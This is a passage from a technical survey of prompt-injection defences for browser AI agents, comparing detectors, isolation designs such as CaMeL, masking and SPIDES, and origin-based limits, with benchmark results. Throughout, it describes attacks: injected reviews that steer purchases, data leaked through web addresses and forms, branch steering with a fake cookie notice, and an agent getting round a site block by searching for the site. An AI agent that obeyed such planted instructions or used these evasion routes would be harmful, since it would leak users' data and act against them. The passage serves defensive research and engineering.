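| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 (14.3%) | 91.3 (15.1%) | 91.6 (13.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 (21.0%) | 89.0 (21.2%) | 89.7 (19.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 (22.7%) | 90.1 (19.2%) | 90.7 (17.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 (25.3%) | 89.5 (21.0%) | 87.4 (27.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 (4.0%) | 84.9 (3.8%) | 84.4 (4.8%) |

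Detectors' scores and ranking change with the form of the page. GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but loses to it on accessibility trees and screenshots, although all three contain the injection. Screenshots cause larger differences. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.4 on accessibility trees and only 37.5 on screenshots, while a version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on images scored 93.3. Developers therefore need to test a detector on the form of page their agent receives.

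They also need to test mixtures of languages. In 24.4% of the attacked pages, the injection shares no language with the rest of the page. Most often, the injection is in English and the page is in another language.

Models can recognise an attack and still obey it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on pages with planted instructions, and separately asked the same models to classify the pages. In 74% of the cases where a model at least partly followed an injection, it had flagged the page when asked to classify it. This is a good reason to make detection a separate step, even if the same model does both jobs.

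### What false alarms mean for automatic blocking

Half of the test pages in BrowseSafe++ are attacks, but almost none of the pages an agent visits in real use are. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that detectors should therefore be judged at low false-alarm rates. Suppose 10 pages in 10,000 are malicious, and a classifier detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. It flags 9 of the malicious pages and about 100 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

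The share of alarms that are real is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of pages that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When b is very small, even a low f produces far more false alarms than real ones. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight malicious pages per million on the open web. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of this classifier's alarms would be real.

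The assumed 1% is realistic, since BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 0.8% to 1.2% of clean pages at a stricter setting. The same effect appeared during the construction of BrowseSafe++. The production classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, but the six-vote check confirmed only 58,036 attacks among all the candidates. Even allowing for duplicates, at most about 11% of the classifier's alarms can have passed that check.

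Blocking every flagged page would therefore mostly block legitimate ones. False alarms also add up over a task. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 clean pages has an 18% chance of at least one. *WARD* (2026) tested guard models on harmless tasks with an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One earlier guard model flagged 11.6% of the agent's steps and reduced its performance by 9.8%. The smallest WARD model flagged 0.2% and reduced performance by about 0.3%.

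How much a false alarm matters depends on the page. An agent comparing reviews can usually find another source, but an agent making a purchase can't finish its task if the blocked page is the only place to pay. In the example, an alarm raises the chance that a page is malicious from 0.1% to about 8%. That justifies a second check by a slower model, or extra caution about the agent's next action, but it's a poor basis for blocking the page outright.

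### When the attacker adapts

The detection scores come from tests using attacks that nobody had revised to beat the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against attackers who did revise their attacks, and all of them failed.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and marking | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
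| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Hidden checks use a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

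In each of the researchers' automated attacks, a program proposed an attack, observed the result, kept what worked and tried again. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of the defences. Only 2% of a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, but a search designed for it raised the success rate to 96%.

The tests favoured the attacker, who had ample computing power and could see how confident each classifier was. The study describes its version of spotlighting as using delimiters, which Hines and colleagues themselves advise against, so the result does not directly cover datamarking or encoding. The researchers still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. They add that, in earlier work on image models, training gave real robustness only when developers kept optimising the attacks during training, as CoDeL and CoER now do.

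Defenders reply that layers make attacks harder and that later models resist them far better. BrowseSafe++ provides some support for the first claim. Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its injection up to 64 times on each of 1,024 tasks. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite alone, the attacker succeeded on 78.9% of tasks within eight attempts and 93.6% within 64. With BrowseSafe-Guard checking the pages, these figures fell to 60.4% and 84.2%, and the average number of attempts rose from about 10 to 17. The guard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, from 97.9% to 91.2%.

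This does make attacks harder, but only slightly for an attacker who can automate the attempts and practise in private. In 14 cases the attacker reached the goal even though the guard had blocked the page, sometimes because the goal was only to disrupt the task.

The evidence on later models is also mixed. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.7% of tasks, against GPT-5.5 on 65.2%, and against the other five models tested on 79% to 95%. Sonnet 5's rate was only 7.9% for attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, was among the weaker models, so newer models are not necessarily more resistant. The test left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better. Before any revision, the original injections succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks against any of the seven models, so a test with fixed attacks would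 have made all of them look safe.

A low rate in such a test shows only that a particular attacker failed within a particular budget. A more persistent one might succeed, and the same caution applies to the lower rates that vendors publish for their own products. Developers also can't multiply the failure rates of the layers. A model that resists 90% of attacks and a classifier that catches 90% would together let through 1% if they failed independently, but an adaptive attacker looks for text that defeats both at once. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that combining several classifiers did not stop such attacks.

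Users may not notice when the layers fail. In the test with BrowseSafe-Guard, 194 attacks changed something the agent had access to, and in 182 of these the agent also completed the user's task.

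## Hiding untrusted page content from the model that acts

With marking, training and scanning, the model that chooses the agent's actions still reads text that an attacker may have written. Isolation keeps that text away from the model, so an attacker who plants instructions in a review, for example, gains nothing by rewording them.

### Splitting the agent into two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

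Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to have the quarantined model summarise VAR1, and the controller stores the result as VAR2. A third command displays VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names, not the email or the summary.

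Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model, because a listed category can't contain a new instruction. He still called his solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and one mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. The summary could also trick the user into pasting private data into a hostile site.

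*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal account of the pattern. An injection cannot add an action to the plan, but it can cause harm by making the quarantined model return a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Suppose the user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant will send the document there.

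Google DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL to fix this flaw (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The planning model turns the user's request into a short program before any model reads the notes. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies rules based on those records. For example, it must ask the user before sending the document unless the recipient's address is already known and trusted. According to the CaMeL paper, someone has to write and maintain these rules, and users who see too many approval requests may start accepting them all.

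Tracking values does not catch every leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that sends the number 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and 0 if it gives another. Neither number comes from the private notes, but an attacker who controls the answer can use the number to learn something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this leak.

### Why web pages are harder to isolate

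CaMeL's planner can write a whole program in advance because each of its tools has a fixed function. A function that sends email always sends email, and the planner can work out how to call it without reading any messages. In a browser, the effect of an action depends on the page. A click at the same point on the screen may open a product, submit an order or delete an account, and many buttons appear only after an earlier click. An agent therefore normally has to see the page to choose its next action, and the page with the checkout button can also contain untrusted text, such as a customer review.

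Researchers have published three main ways round this problem, which require different preparation.

| Approach | What the planning model sees | What someone must prepare for each site |
|---|---|---|
| Planning every branch in advance | Only the user's request | Nothing |
| Planning over typed site interfaces | The request and a description of the site's functions | A complete set of documented functions |
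| Untrusted Content Masking | The page, with its untrusted parts hidden | Labels for the untrusted parts |

### Planning every branch in advance

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) never showed the planner the screen, an approach they call single-shot planning. The planner writes a program that covers every situation it predicts, such as a cookie notice blocking the page. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and finds the coordinates of buttons. Another quarantined model compares the description with what the planner predicted and returns true or false, and the program branches on the result.

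The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, where tools have fixed meanings. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

The design also makes the agent much less capable. The researchers tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, the isolated version completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five. UI-TARS, a small open model, also did worse under isolation at the first attempt, completing 51 of the tasks that OSWorld can check automatically, compared with 60 undefended. Its score was higher under isolation, 29.0% compared with 24.4%, when it was allowed three attempts. Counting repeated attempts is generous for a shopping agent, since each failed attempt could leave the user with a wrong order.

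An attacker cannot add a branch to the program but may be able to choose which existing branch it takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. When the program looked for a notice to dismiss, as planned, the vision model returned the advertisement's position, and the click took the agent to the attacker's site. A check against the page's code caught the simplest version of the attack but missed one in which the advertisement's frame was disguised as a cookie notice.

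In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that branch steering attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 test cases against single-shot planning, almost as many as the 67 against an agent with no isolation. They tested a version of single-shot planning without CaMeL's rules about data, which are hard to apply to bare clicks.

Their remedy, COBRA, gives each branch its own limits before the agent reads anything from the web. The limits cover the sites the branch may contact and, where a description of the site is available, the operations it may request and the values it may send. No attack succeeded in 199 test cases, and the limits blocked legitimate actions in only 4 of 138 runs without an attack. But COBRA needs a description of what a site's requests mean. In a separate test without one, it stopped attacks that contacted other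 sites but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on.

### Planning over typed site interfaces

In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) propose replacing clicks with named functions whose inputs, outputs and effects the planner knows in advance. To buy the earphones, the planner could write a program that searches the shop, removes products above the user's budget, sorts the rest by rating and adds the best one to the basket. If a step requires judgement, such as deciding whether a review complains about the fit, the program can call a quarantined model that returns an answer of a fixed type.

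The protection comes from finishing the program before any function runs, not from the functions themselves. A trusted function for fetching reviews will return a hostile review along with the others, and a model that reads it before choosing its next action is as exposed as one reading the page.

Six annotators examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other sites. They judged that 81% could run as fixed programs with no model, and that the other 19% needed only a quarantined model. None required new instructions from the site. But these figures hold only if every site offers a complete set of functions. WebArena's forum has 16, enough for only 33% of its tasks. The approach also cannot handle tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted content, such as reading the user's email and carrying out the requests in it.

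Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly the same team, built a working version called Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. They prepared the interfaces for four WebArena sites by hand, using fixed scripts to drive the browser where a site had no suitable function. Baya writes a program, tests it against simulated responses and then runs it on the live site. If the program fails, the planner receives an error message with the website content removed and can revise the program up to three times.

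Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent and 66.7% for one that could also use the sites' functions. None of 84 planted attacks succeeded with any of the three models tested for security. The higher completion rate is surprising for a security measure, and Chow and colleagues suggest that writing a program over well-described functions is easier than finding the right buttons. On the shop's administration site, however, two of the three models did better when they could choose each action as they went.

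Baya took about five and a half minutes and cost $0.70 per task, compared with one minute and $0.16 for the ordinary browser agent. Those figures exclude the work of building the interfaces and updating them when a site changes. Automating that work creates another opening for attackers, because an agent exploring a live site might read a planted instruction and write it into one of the functions, which would compromise every later task that used it.

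### Masking the untrusted parts of a page

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that lets the agent keep looking at pages and choosing its actions one at a time. The site operator labels every element that contains untrusted content. A script replaces the content of those elements with placeholders before the agent sees the page, and does the same for anything that loads later.

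On the earphones page, the agent still sees the product's name, the £79 price and the checkout button. It sees a placeholder such as "review:1" instead of the review, and another instead of the advertisement. It can also still see the digits of the saved card, because this method hides untrusted content but not private content.

If the agent needs information from the review, it sends a quarantined model the placeholder's name, a question and the required answer type. The answer can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or one option from a list. For example, the agent might send the question "How many stars did the reviewer give, from 1 to 5?" and receive the number 4. It might then send "Does the review mention a weak battery?" and receive "yes".

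The quarantined model also writes a sentence or two of reasoning, but the software discards it and passes on only an answer of the requested type. A planted instruction to order a different product may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot order anything or pass the instruction on. The software also limits the agent to five questions about each element and ten options per list, which makes it hard for the agent to reconstruct hidden text by guessing.

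Some tasks need actual text, such as a person's name. For these, the researchers added a fallback that shows the user the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, which the user can approve, edit or reject. Security then depends on the user noticing anything malicious.

Nikolić and colleagues tested masking on ten websites they built, including a bank, a shop and a forum. Each site had ten tasks, half of which required information from untrusted content. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. The median cost per task rose to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the baseline, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking, which the researchers attribute to the agent having less clutter to look through.

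In a further test on 41 types of task on GitLab, a widely used platform for software projects, masking preserved most of the agents' performance. The agents declared four types of task unsolvable because the answer was free text. The approval fallback brought completion back to the level of undefended agents.

Chow and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to masking. On 154 GitLab tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the acting model, masking completed 75.3%, Baya 92.9% and an ordinary browser agent 64.9%. Masking cost an average of $4.01 per task, about 25 times as much as the ordinary agent. Nikolić and colleagues found a ratio of at most 1.84, but they report medians, while Chow and colleagues report averages, which a few long failures can raise sharply. Chow and colleagues also let the masking agent take 120 steps but stopped the ordinary one after 30. Given these differences, it is worth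 measuring masking's cost on one's own agent before budgeting for it.

Nikolić and colleagues tested security with WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in GitLab issues (bug reports or change requests). The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. They set the agent a task it could complete only by reading the planted text, and they made the issue titles more plausible. They also had another model rewrite the attacks over several rounds, which produced new versions of three of the twelve.

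Against Claude Sonnet 4, 17% of the strengthened attacks succeeded with no defence, 8% with a defensive prompt and none with masking. Chow and colleagues also saw no successes in 48 GitLab attack scenarios. Most of the strengthened attacks failed even without a defence, so their complete failure against masking is weak evidence by itself. The better argument for masking is that its design keeps injected instructions from reaching the acting model, however persuasive their wording, but only if every piece of untrusted content is labelled correctly.

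### Who labels the page, and how accurately

Nikolić and colleagues assume that the site operator is honest. Masking could therefore hide a hostile calendar invitation like the one Zenity used against Comet, because the attacker does not run the calendar. It does not protect an agent on a fake shop or on the scam documentation page that Zscaler found, where the attacker writes the whole page and decides what to label. Nikolić and colleagues suggest masking content on a list of trusted sites and relying on probabilistic defences elsewhere.

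The researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand with modest effort, using 15 to 30 CSS selectors for each site. A CSS selector is a pattern that picks out parts of a page by their code, so one selector can cover every review on a site. But the operator has to know where all the untrusted content is, and third-party scripts make that difficult.

To test the effect of one missing label, the researchers left one element unmasked, the issue description, where WASP plants its attacks. Security again depended on whether the model obeyed the injected text, and the attack success rate rose from zero to 6%, close to the 8% for the defensive prompt. The agent's instructions still warned it about malicious content, which may have kept the rate down.

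The researchers hope that websites will eventually mark untrusted content themselves. Until then, a model could infer the labels. To test this, they replaced all the text on a page with a note of its length, so planted instructions could not influence the result, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the remaining code with a short description of the site. They then compared the model's selectors with their own, grouping elements by type.

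| Site | Correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Missed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

The three percentages for each site add up to about 100, so the "missed" column is a share of all element types and understates how often the model missed untrusted ones. Of the element types that were untrusted, the model missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. An attacker needs only one missed type that accepts text. Masking with automatic labels is therefore a probabilistic defence on those sites, even though the script that hides the content is deterministic.

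### How false data gets through

Correct labels stop injected instructions but not data injection, because the quarantined model can still return a false answer to the agent. Suppose the user wants earphones with no reported connection faults, and the agent uses the quarantined model to check whether each review mentions one. If a review makes the model return "no", the agent may buy a faulty pair even though it is following the user's request exactly.

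Nikolić and colleagues looked for attacks of this kind on GitLab, assuming an attacker who could make the quarantined model return any answer of the permitted type. Most would only have disrupted the task, but two were security risks. In one, the user asks the agent to add a colleague, stefan01, to a project as a developer. The agent searches for "stefan" and gets a list of masked usernames. The quarantined model checks them in turn, and the agent adds the first one it identifies as stefan01. An attacker who has registered a similar name, worded to mislead the quarantined model, could be added instead.

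This attack takes some luck, since the attacker has to guess both the task and the search term. It also leaves a clue, because the real stefan01 is in the same list. The researchers suggest checking every candidate and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering. For reviews, the agent can ask its question about each one separately, with no memory of the others. A single hostile review then cannot affect how the model reads the rest, so the attacker has to control a large share of the reviews to change the overall result.

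A reviewer can also lie, which could mislead a human shopper just as well. Piet and colleagues exclude such deception from their threat model. They also distinguish hijacking, in which the attacker adds new actions, from what they call outcome manipulation, in which the attacker can only influence choices that the task already contains. This limits the attacker, but the harm can still be serious when the choice is who receives a payment or gains access to an account.

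Zverev and colleagues tested masking against an attacker who could dictate the output of any model that read planted text. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks still succeeded, because masking does not track what the acting model does with the quarantined model's answers. Stopping these attacks requires something like CaMeL's records of where each value came from, along with rules for what an agent may do with values from untrusted sources.

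## Limiting the sites an agent may use and the data it may carry between them

Masking restricts what the acting model reads. Developers can also restrict which sites the agent visits and what data it carries between them, so that an agent that follows an injected instruction can leak less data to fewer places. These limits range from a list of permitted sites to a label on every piece of text. The coarser limits work on existing websites, while the finer ones need help from site operators.

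### Limiting the agent to the sites a task needs

Google's design for Gemini in Chrome is called Agent Origin Sets. According to Parker, a gating function decides which origins are relevant to each task and sorts them into two sets. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. The browser does not send the model content from any frame whose origin is in neither set. The agent can therefore take data only from a limited list of sites and send it only to the writable ones.

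An attacker who could get the gating function to add a site would defeat the scheme, so Google keeps web content away from that function. The model that plans the agent's actions can propose a new origin but cannot add one. Before the agent opens a page at the proposed origin, a separate model, also shielded from web content, checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The same model checks any navigation to a new origin that a page starts by itself.

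Web addresses need their own check, because opening an address sends its text to a server. In Zenity's attack on Comet, the agent leaked a file's contents by putting them in an address on the attacker's site. A deterministic check in Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, which should rule out an address made up to carry someone's password.

For the earphones task, the gating function might make the shop writable and a price comparison site read-only, and exclude the advertiser. The agent would then never see the advertisement. It would still see the hostile review, because the review belongs to the shop's origin, and the review could make the agent order the wrong product there.

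Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first release was simpler and tracked only the read-writable set. It is therefore unclear whether the browser limited what the agent could read. In tests about two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini read frames from other origins. However, they had asked it about the page containing the frames, and Google may count that as content the user chose to share. They also point out that Google has not explained how the gating function determines relevance, or how well it resists malicious input.

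Google's later *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeats that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the immediate task but does not mention a separate read-only set. The August article also says that company rules that stop employees sending sensitive data to public AI models now cover agents, and that an agent cannot open or export anything its employee could not. Chromium (2025), the open-source code on which Chrome is built, includes a check on navigation between origins and tests for it. But the check runs only when a feature flag is on, so its presence in the code does not show that users have it.

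### Limiting what the agent may do on each site

Permission to use a site can cover far more than the task requires. An agent given access to GitLab to comment on an issue could also delete the project. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the agent to particular operations on each site.

The ceLLMate paper reports a simpler first attempt, which blocked an agent from navigating directly to a forbidden site. The agent got around the block by searching for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. Rules about clicks are also hard to write, because a click's effect depends on the page. ceLLMate therefore checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a site's server. A request to place an order has the same form however the agent reached the button.

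The software that enforces these limits needs a way to match each web request to an action. Meng and colleagues propose that site operators publish this information in a file called an agent sitemap, which covers actions such as "view cart" and "place order". The operator or another trusted party also writes a set of policies for those actions. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for no more than $50. A language model that sees only the user's instruction and the available policies picks the narrowest set of policies that allows the task and fills in the $50 limit. The user confirms the choice, and the browser then blocks any web request that the policies don't allow. A counter can stop the agent from getting round the limit by placing two orders for $49 each.

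In a test with 209 tasks, three models chose the right policies 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of site. Filling in the limits was harder, and on the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value, the models got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. Some of the mistakes gave the agent permissions it didn't need, which is one reason the user has to confirm the permissions.

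To test security, the researchers assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and replaced it with 12 scripts that attempted harmful actions on GitLab, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It slowed page loading by 7.25% with 100 entries in the sitemap and by 15% with 300, which are small delays compared with a model's processing time.

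But all 12 scripts needed actions that the policies did not allow. The agent had permission to comment on issues, and ceLLMate does not examine what a comment contains or whether planted text prompted it. In the earphones example, a policy that allows one order of up to £80 would stop the agent from buying a £500 laptop, but would not prevent a hostile review from steering it to a different pair at £79. Meng and colleagues leave such attacks to finer policies and other defences.

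ceLLMate also depends on the rest of the browser. The prototype is a Chrome extension and assumes that no malicious extension is interfering with its requests, although rogue extensions have since been shown to hijack several browsing agents. If a sitemap omits an action, the agent is no safer than before on that point. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that the approach burdens web developers and works only if they write correct policies.

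### Following data from one site to another

A list of sites or actions does not record where a piece of text came from, so an agent with permission to read the user's email and post on a forum could post the email there. In a June 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues used SOPBench to measure how often agents make such transfers and proposed a defence called SOPGuard.

In each main SOPBench test, the user first asks the agent to handle private information on one site, such as a bank's, and then to do something ordinary on another, such as replying to a comment. The second site contains planted text instructing the agent to write the private information there. The benchmark combines ten kinds of private site with five kinds of destination: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic, which avoids exposing real users' data. A run counts as a violation only if the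 agent writes exactly the information the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested five browsers and six models, though not in every combination. They ran the open-source VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS 100 times for each of the 50 pairs of sites. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran those only three times per pair with each model. Across these manual runs, the violation rate was between 61% and 67% for Atlas and for Comet with each of its three models. Comet had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's crude injection, but that refusal was evidently a poor guide to how it would respond to a more plausible one.

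The attacks' success rate depended heavily on the destination. In BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, handwritten attacks succeeded 3% to 42% of the time on Reddit pages, depending on the kind of private site, but 81% to 100% of the time on Google Forms. Forms often ask for personal details, so the attacker's request may look normal there. An automated attacker that kept revising its text raised the Reddit range to 31%–73%.

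BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. Every time it posted a summary of a page, it included private text from another site's frame. It leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injection.

SOPGuard attaches an origin label to everything the agent reads. Derived text carries the labels of all its sources, so if the agent combines a bank balance with a date from an email, the result carries both labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs from that origin, SOPGuard pauses the action, tells the user which origins are involved and asks for approval.

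It is difficult to tell which earlier items contributed to a piece of text. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify the sources, because labelling everything the agent writes with every site it has visited would give users constant false warnings. Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of human annotators on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten origins, while GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse.

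Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to zero, with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no measurable change in how many the agent completed. SOPGuard caught every unauthorised transfer in the benchmark, but a transfer the user approves does not count as a violation, so whether the data stays private still depends on what the user approves.

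The result also doesn't fully hold against an adaptive attack. SOPGuard compares two origins deterministically, but a model that has read the attacker's text assigns the labels. Wang and colleagues tried injections that also told the model to name the wrong source. Handwritten versions had almost no effect, and automated ones raised the violation rate slightly after many more attempts. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. SOPGuard is therefore a probabilistic defence, although a much stronger one than relying on instructions to the model.

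### Labelling trust and permitted readers

In information-flow control, developers label data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, so the labelling doesn't depend on the model. Ordinary software keeps the labels attached as the data moves and blocks actions that break the rules. The idea dates from the 1970s. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, applied it to browsing agents.

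The user first lists the sites whose operators they trust. Those operators then mark the parts of each page with two labels, written here as (I, R). The integrity label I is either trusted or untrusted. The reader label R is the set of parties that may receive the content, which can include the user, particular origins or everyone. SPIDES treats everything from a site not on the user's list as untrusted and public. The operator of the earphones shop might label its page like this:

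| Content | Integrity (I) | Permitted readers (R) | What the agent sees at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and £79 price | Trusted | Everyone | The text |
| Customer review | Untrusted | Everyone | A placeholder |
| Last digits of the saved card | Trusted | The user and the shop | A placeholder |

SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context, (I_c, R_c), which starts as trusted and readable by everyone. It hides a piece of content if showing it would make the context's label stricter, that is, when

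(I_c = trusted and I = untrusted) or R_c ⊈ R.

The first part hides the review, and the second hides the card because the context may go to everyone, but the card only to the user and the shop.

The agent can use a placeholder without seeing the value it hides. It can type that value into a form, or send it to a quarantined model, whose answer comes back as another placeholder. Unlike the masking method of Nikolić and colleagues, SPIDES lets this answer be free text, because the acting model does not see it. The agent can also ask to reveal a value, but the context then takes on that value's restrictions. Revealing the card sets R_c to the user and the shop. Revealing the review sets I_c to untrusted, and I_c then stays untrusted.

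Before the agent acts, SPIDES checks one or both of two conditions:

- **Trusted action (P_T):** I_c is trusted, and so is every value used in the action.
- **Permitted flow (P_F):** o ∈ R_a ∩ R_c, where o is the origin that will receive the data and R_a is the set of readers allowed to see all the hidden values in the action. If those values have reader sets R₁ to Rₙ, then R_a = R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site may use the user's account, so these actions require P_T. Typing without submitting, or taking any of these actions on an untrusted site, requires either P_T or P_F. The agent may always look at a page but may never run its own code there. If an action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user.

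If the agent has revealed the card but not the review, the context is still trusted, so the agent can click the button to buy the earphones without asking. Once it has revealed the review, P_T fails and the same click needs the user's approval. If the review contains an instruction to type the card's digits into a form in the advertisement and the agent tries to follow it, SPIDES stops the agent and asks the user. P_T fails as before, and P_F also fails because the advertiser is not one of the card's permitted readers.

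The word "or" in the rule for typing leaves a gap that the researchers accept. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, P_T holds and the agent may send the card's digits to any site. This lets users ask the agent to move information between sites, but it also means that SPIDES guards against attackers and not against a model that mistakenly sends private data to the wrong place.

### How the defences compare

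Zverev and colleagues built a benchmark called MicroNet to compare SPIDES with SOPGuard and masking. It has 28 linked websites with 470 pages, and the user trusts 16 of the sites. It includes 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Half the attacks try to cause an unauthorised action and half try to leak data. As in the researchers' other results, an attacker controls the output of any model that reads a planted instruction. The table gives the range across five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

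| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% to 95.7% | 58% to 91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | 58% to 93% |
| Masking | 4.6% to 6.8% | 43% to 68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% |

The two figures for agents with no defence, and the completion rates for SOPGuard and masking, combine results that the researchers report separately for different types of attack and task.

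SOPGuard does poorly mostly because it is meant to stop data from leaking between origins, and only 17 of MicroNet's 56 attacks attempt that. If it stopped all 17 and every other attack succeeded, the attack success rate would still be about 70%. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well SOPGuard prevents such leaks.

All the attacks that beat masking used false data instead of instructions. Only six attacks were of this kind, and between 43% and 63% of them succeeded, depending on the model. SPIDES stopped them because an agent that reveals a false answer can no longer act on a trusted site without approval. A version of masking that kept the quarantined model's answers hidden also stopped every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES.

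The effect of SPIDES on task completion varies with the model. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 77% of the tasks with it and 88% without. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% with it and 58% without, because Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that content from the acting model. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

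SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers then made every defence request enough approvals to match the security of SPIDES, and SPIDES generally completed the most tasks when only a few approvals were allowed. Both the completion rates and the 0% attack rate assume a user who accepts every harmless request and rejects every harmful one, which real users may not do.

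### Should agents follow the same-origin policy?

Trail of Bits treats each site the user visits as a trust zone that browsers should keep strictly isolated from the others. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that today's agents undo decades of progress in browser security. To preserve the separation between sites, they suggest giving each origin its own isolated agent, recording where all information comes from, and tracking or limiting what moves between sites. SOPGuard and Agent Origin Sets also start from the principle that sites should be kept separate.

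Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither necessary nor sufficient. They support the first claim with a task in which the user asks the agent to check a discount on a speaker against its regular price on another site. The agent has to carry the product's name from one site to the other, which is harmless. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in four, and never merely because the data was crossing between origins.

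The evidence for the second claim comes from an attack that stays on one site. A private message on a social network contains an instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Because the message and the profile share an origin, SOPGuard did not block the attack, which succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped it every time.

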